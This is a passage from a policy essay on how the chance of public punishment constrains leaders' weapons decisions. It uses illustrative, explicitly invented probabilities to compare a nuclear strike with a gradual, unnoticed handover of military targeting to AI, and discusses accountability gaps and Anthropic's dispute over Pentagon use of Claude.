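P(seen) × P(blamed) × P(enough people care) × P(in time) × cost of the punishment,

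where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The leader holds back if this is larger than the expected benefit of using the weapon. Because the probabilities multiply, one low number is enough to remove most of the constraint. If all four are 0.9, the chance of punishment is about 66%. If one falls to 0.1, the chance drops to about 7%, however strongly people feel.

These invented numbers compare a nuclear strike with a gradual handover of targeting to software:

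| Decision | Seen | Blamed | Enough people care | In time | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Gradual handover | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.2% |
| Gradual handover that the press reveals | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.0% |

The public would learn of a nuclear strike within hours, and in the United States people would know that the president had ordered it. The last two conditions are less likely to hold. Most American participants in the 2015 Iran experiment approved of a nuclear strike, so a president would have little reason to fear public punishment for ordering one.

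Timing is just as much of a problem, because voters would hear of a strike only after it had happened. A second-term president can't run again and may care only about the party's prospects or a place in history. Voters therefore have more influence when they choose a president than when a president decides whether to strike, because they can at least reject a candidate who seems too willing to use nuclear weapons.

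A government can also commit in peacetime to limits on its use of weapons. Stanford News reports that Sagan has proposed a principle of "nuclear necessity", under which the United States would never target civilians or use a nuclear weapon on a military target that conventional weapons could destroy. A president could break such a rule, but officers present before a launch would have a clear standard to cite in objecting.

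If the army hands targeting over to AI gradually, voters, journalists and Congress may never see a decision they could oppose, even though the handover could take years and most people say they want a human to decide. For example, if an officer starts with 20 minutes to check each target that an AI system suggests, and the army cuts that time by 10% every month, the officer would have about 1.6 minutes after two years (20 × 0.9²⁴). No single cut would make the news, and at every stage the army could truthfully say that a human approves each strike.

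Blame is also harder to assign. If the software suggests a school as a target and the officer approves it, the officer can blame the software, the developer can blame the officer, and the defense secretary can blame both. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be difficult to hold either operators or developers accountable because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. A leader who expects a captain or a contractor to be blamed has less reason to be careful.

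In the table, press coverage quadruples the chance of punishment without changing anyone's opinion. The Anthropic dispute was somewhat similar, in that terms that would normally have stayed in a private contract became front-page news because Anthropic refused them and then went to court. But this publicity depended on a company being willing to risk its government business, and other suppliers have now seen what happened to Anthropic.

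A supplier also can't report uses of its product that it doesn't know about. The California court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. If the department had used the model to choose targets without human approval, the company might have learned of it only from news reports.
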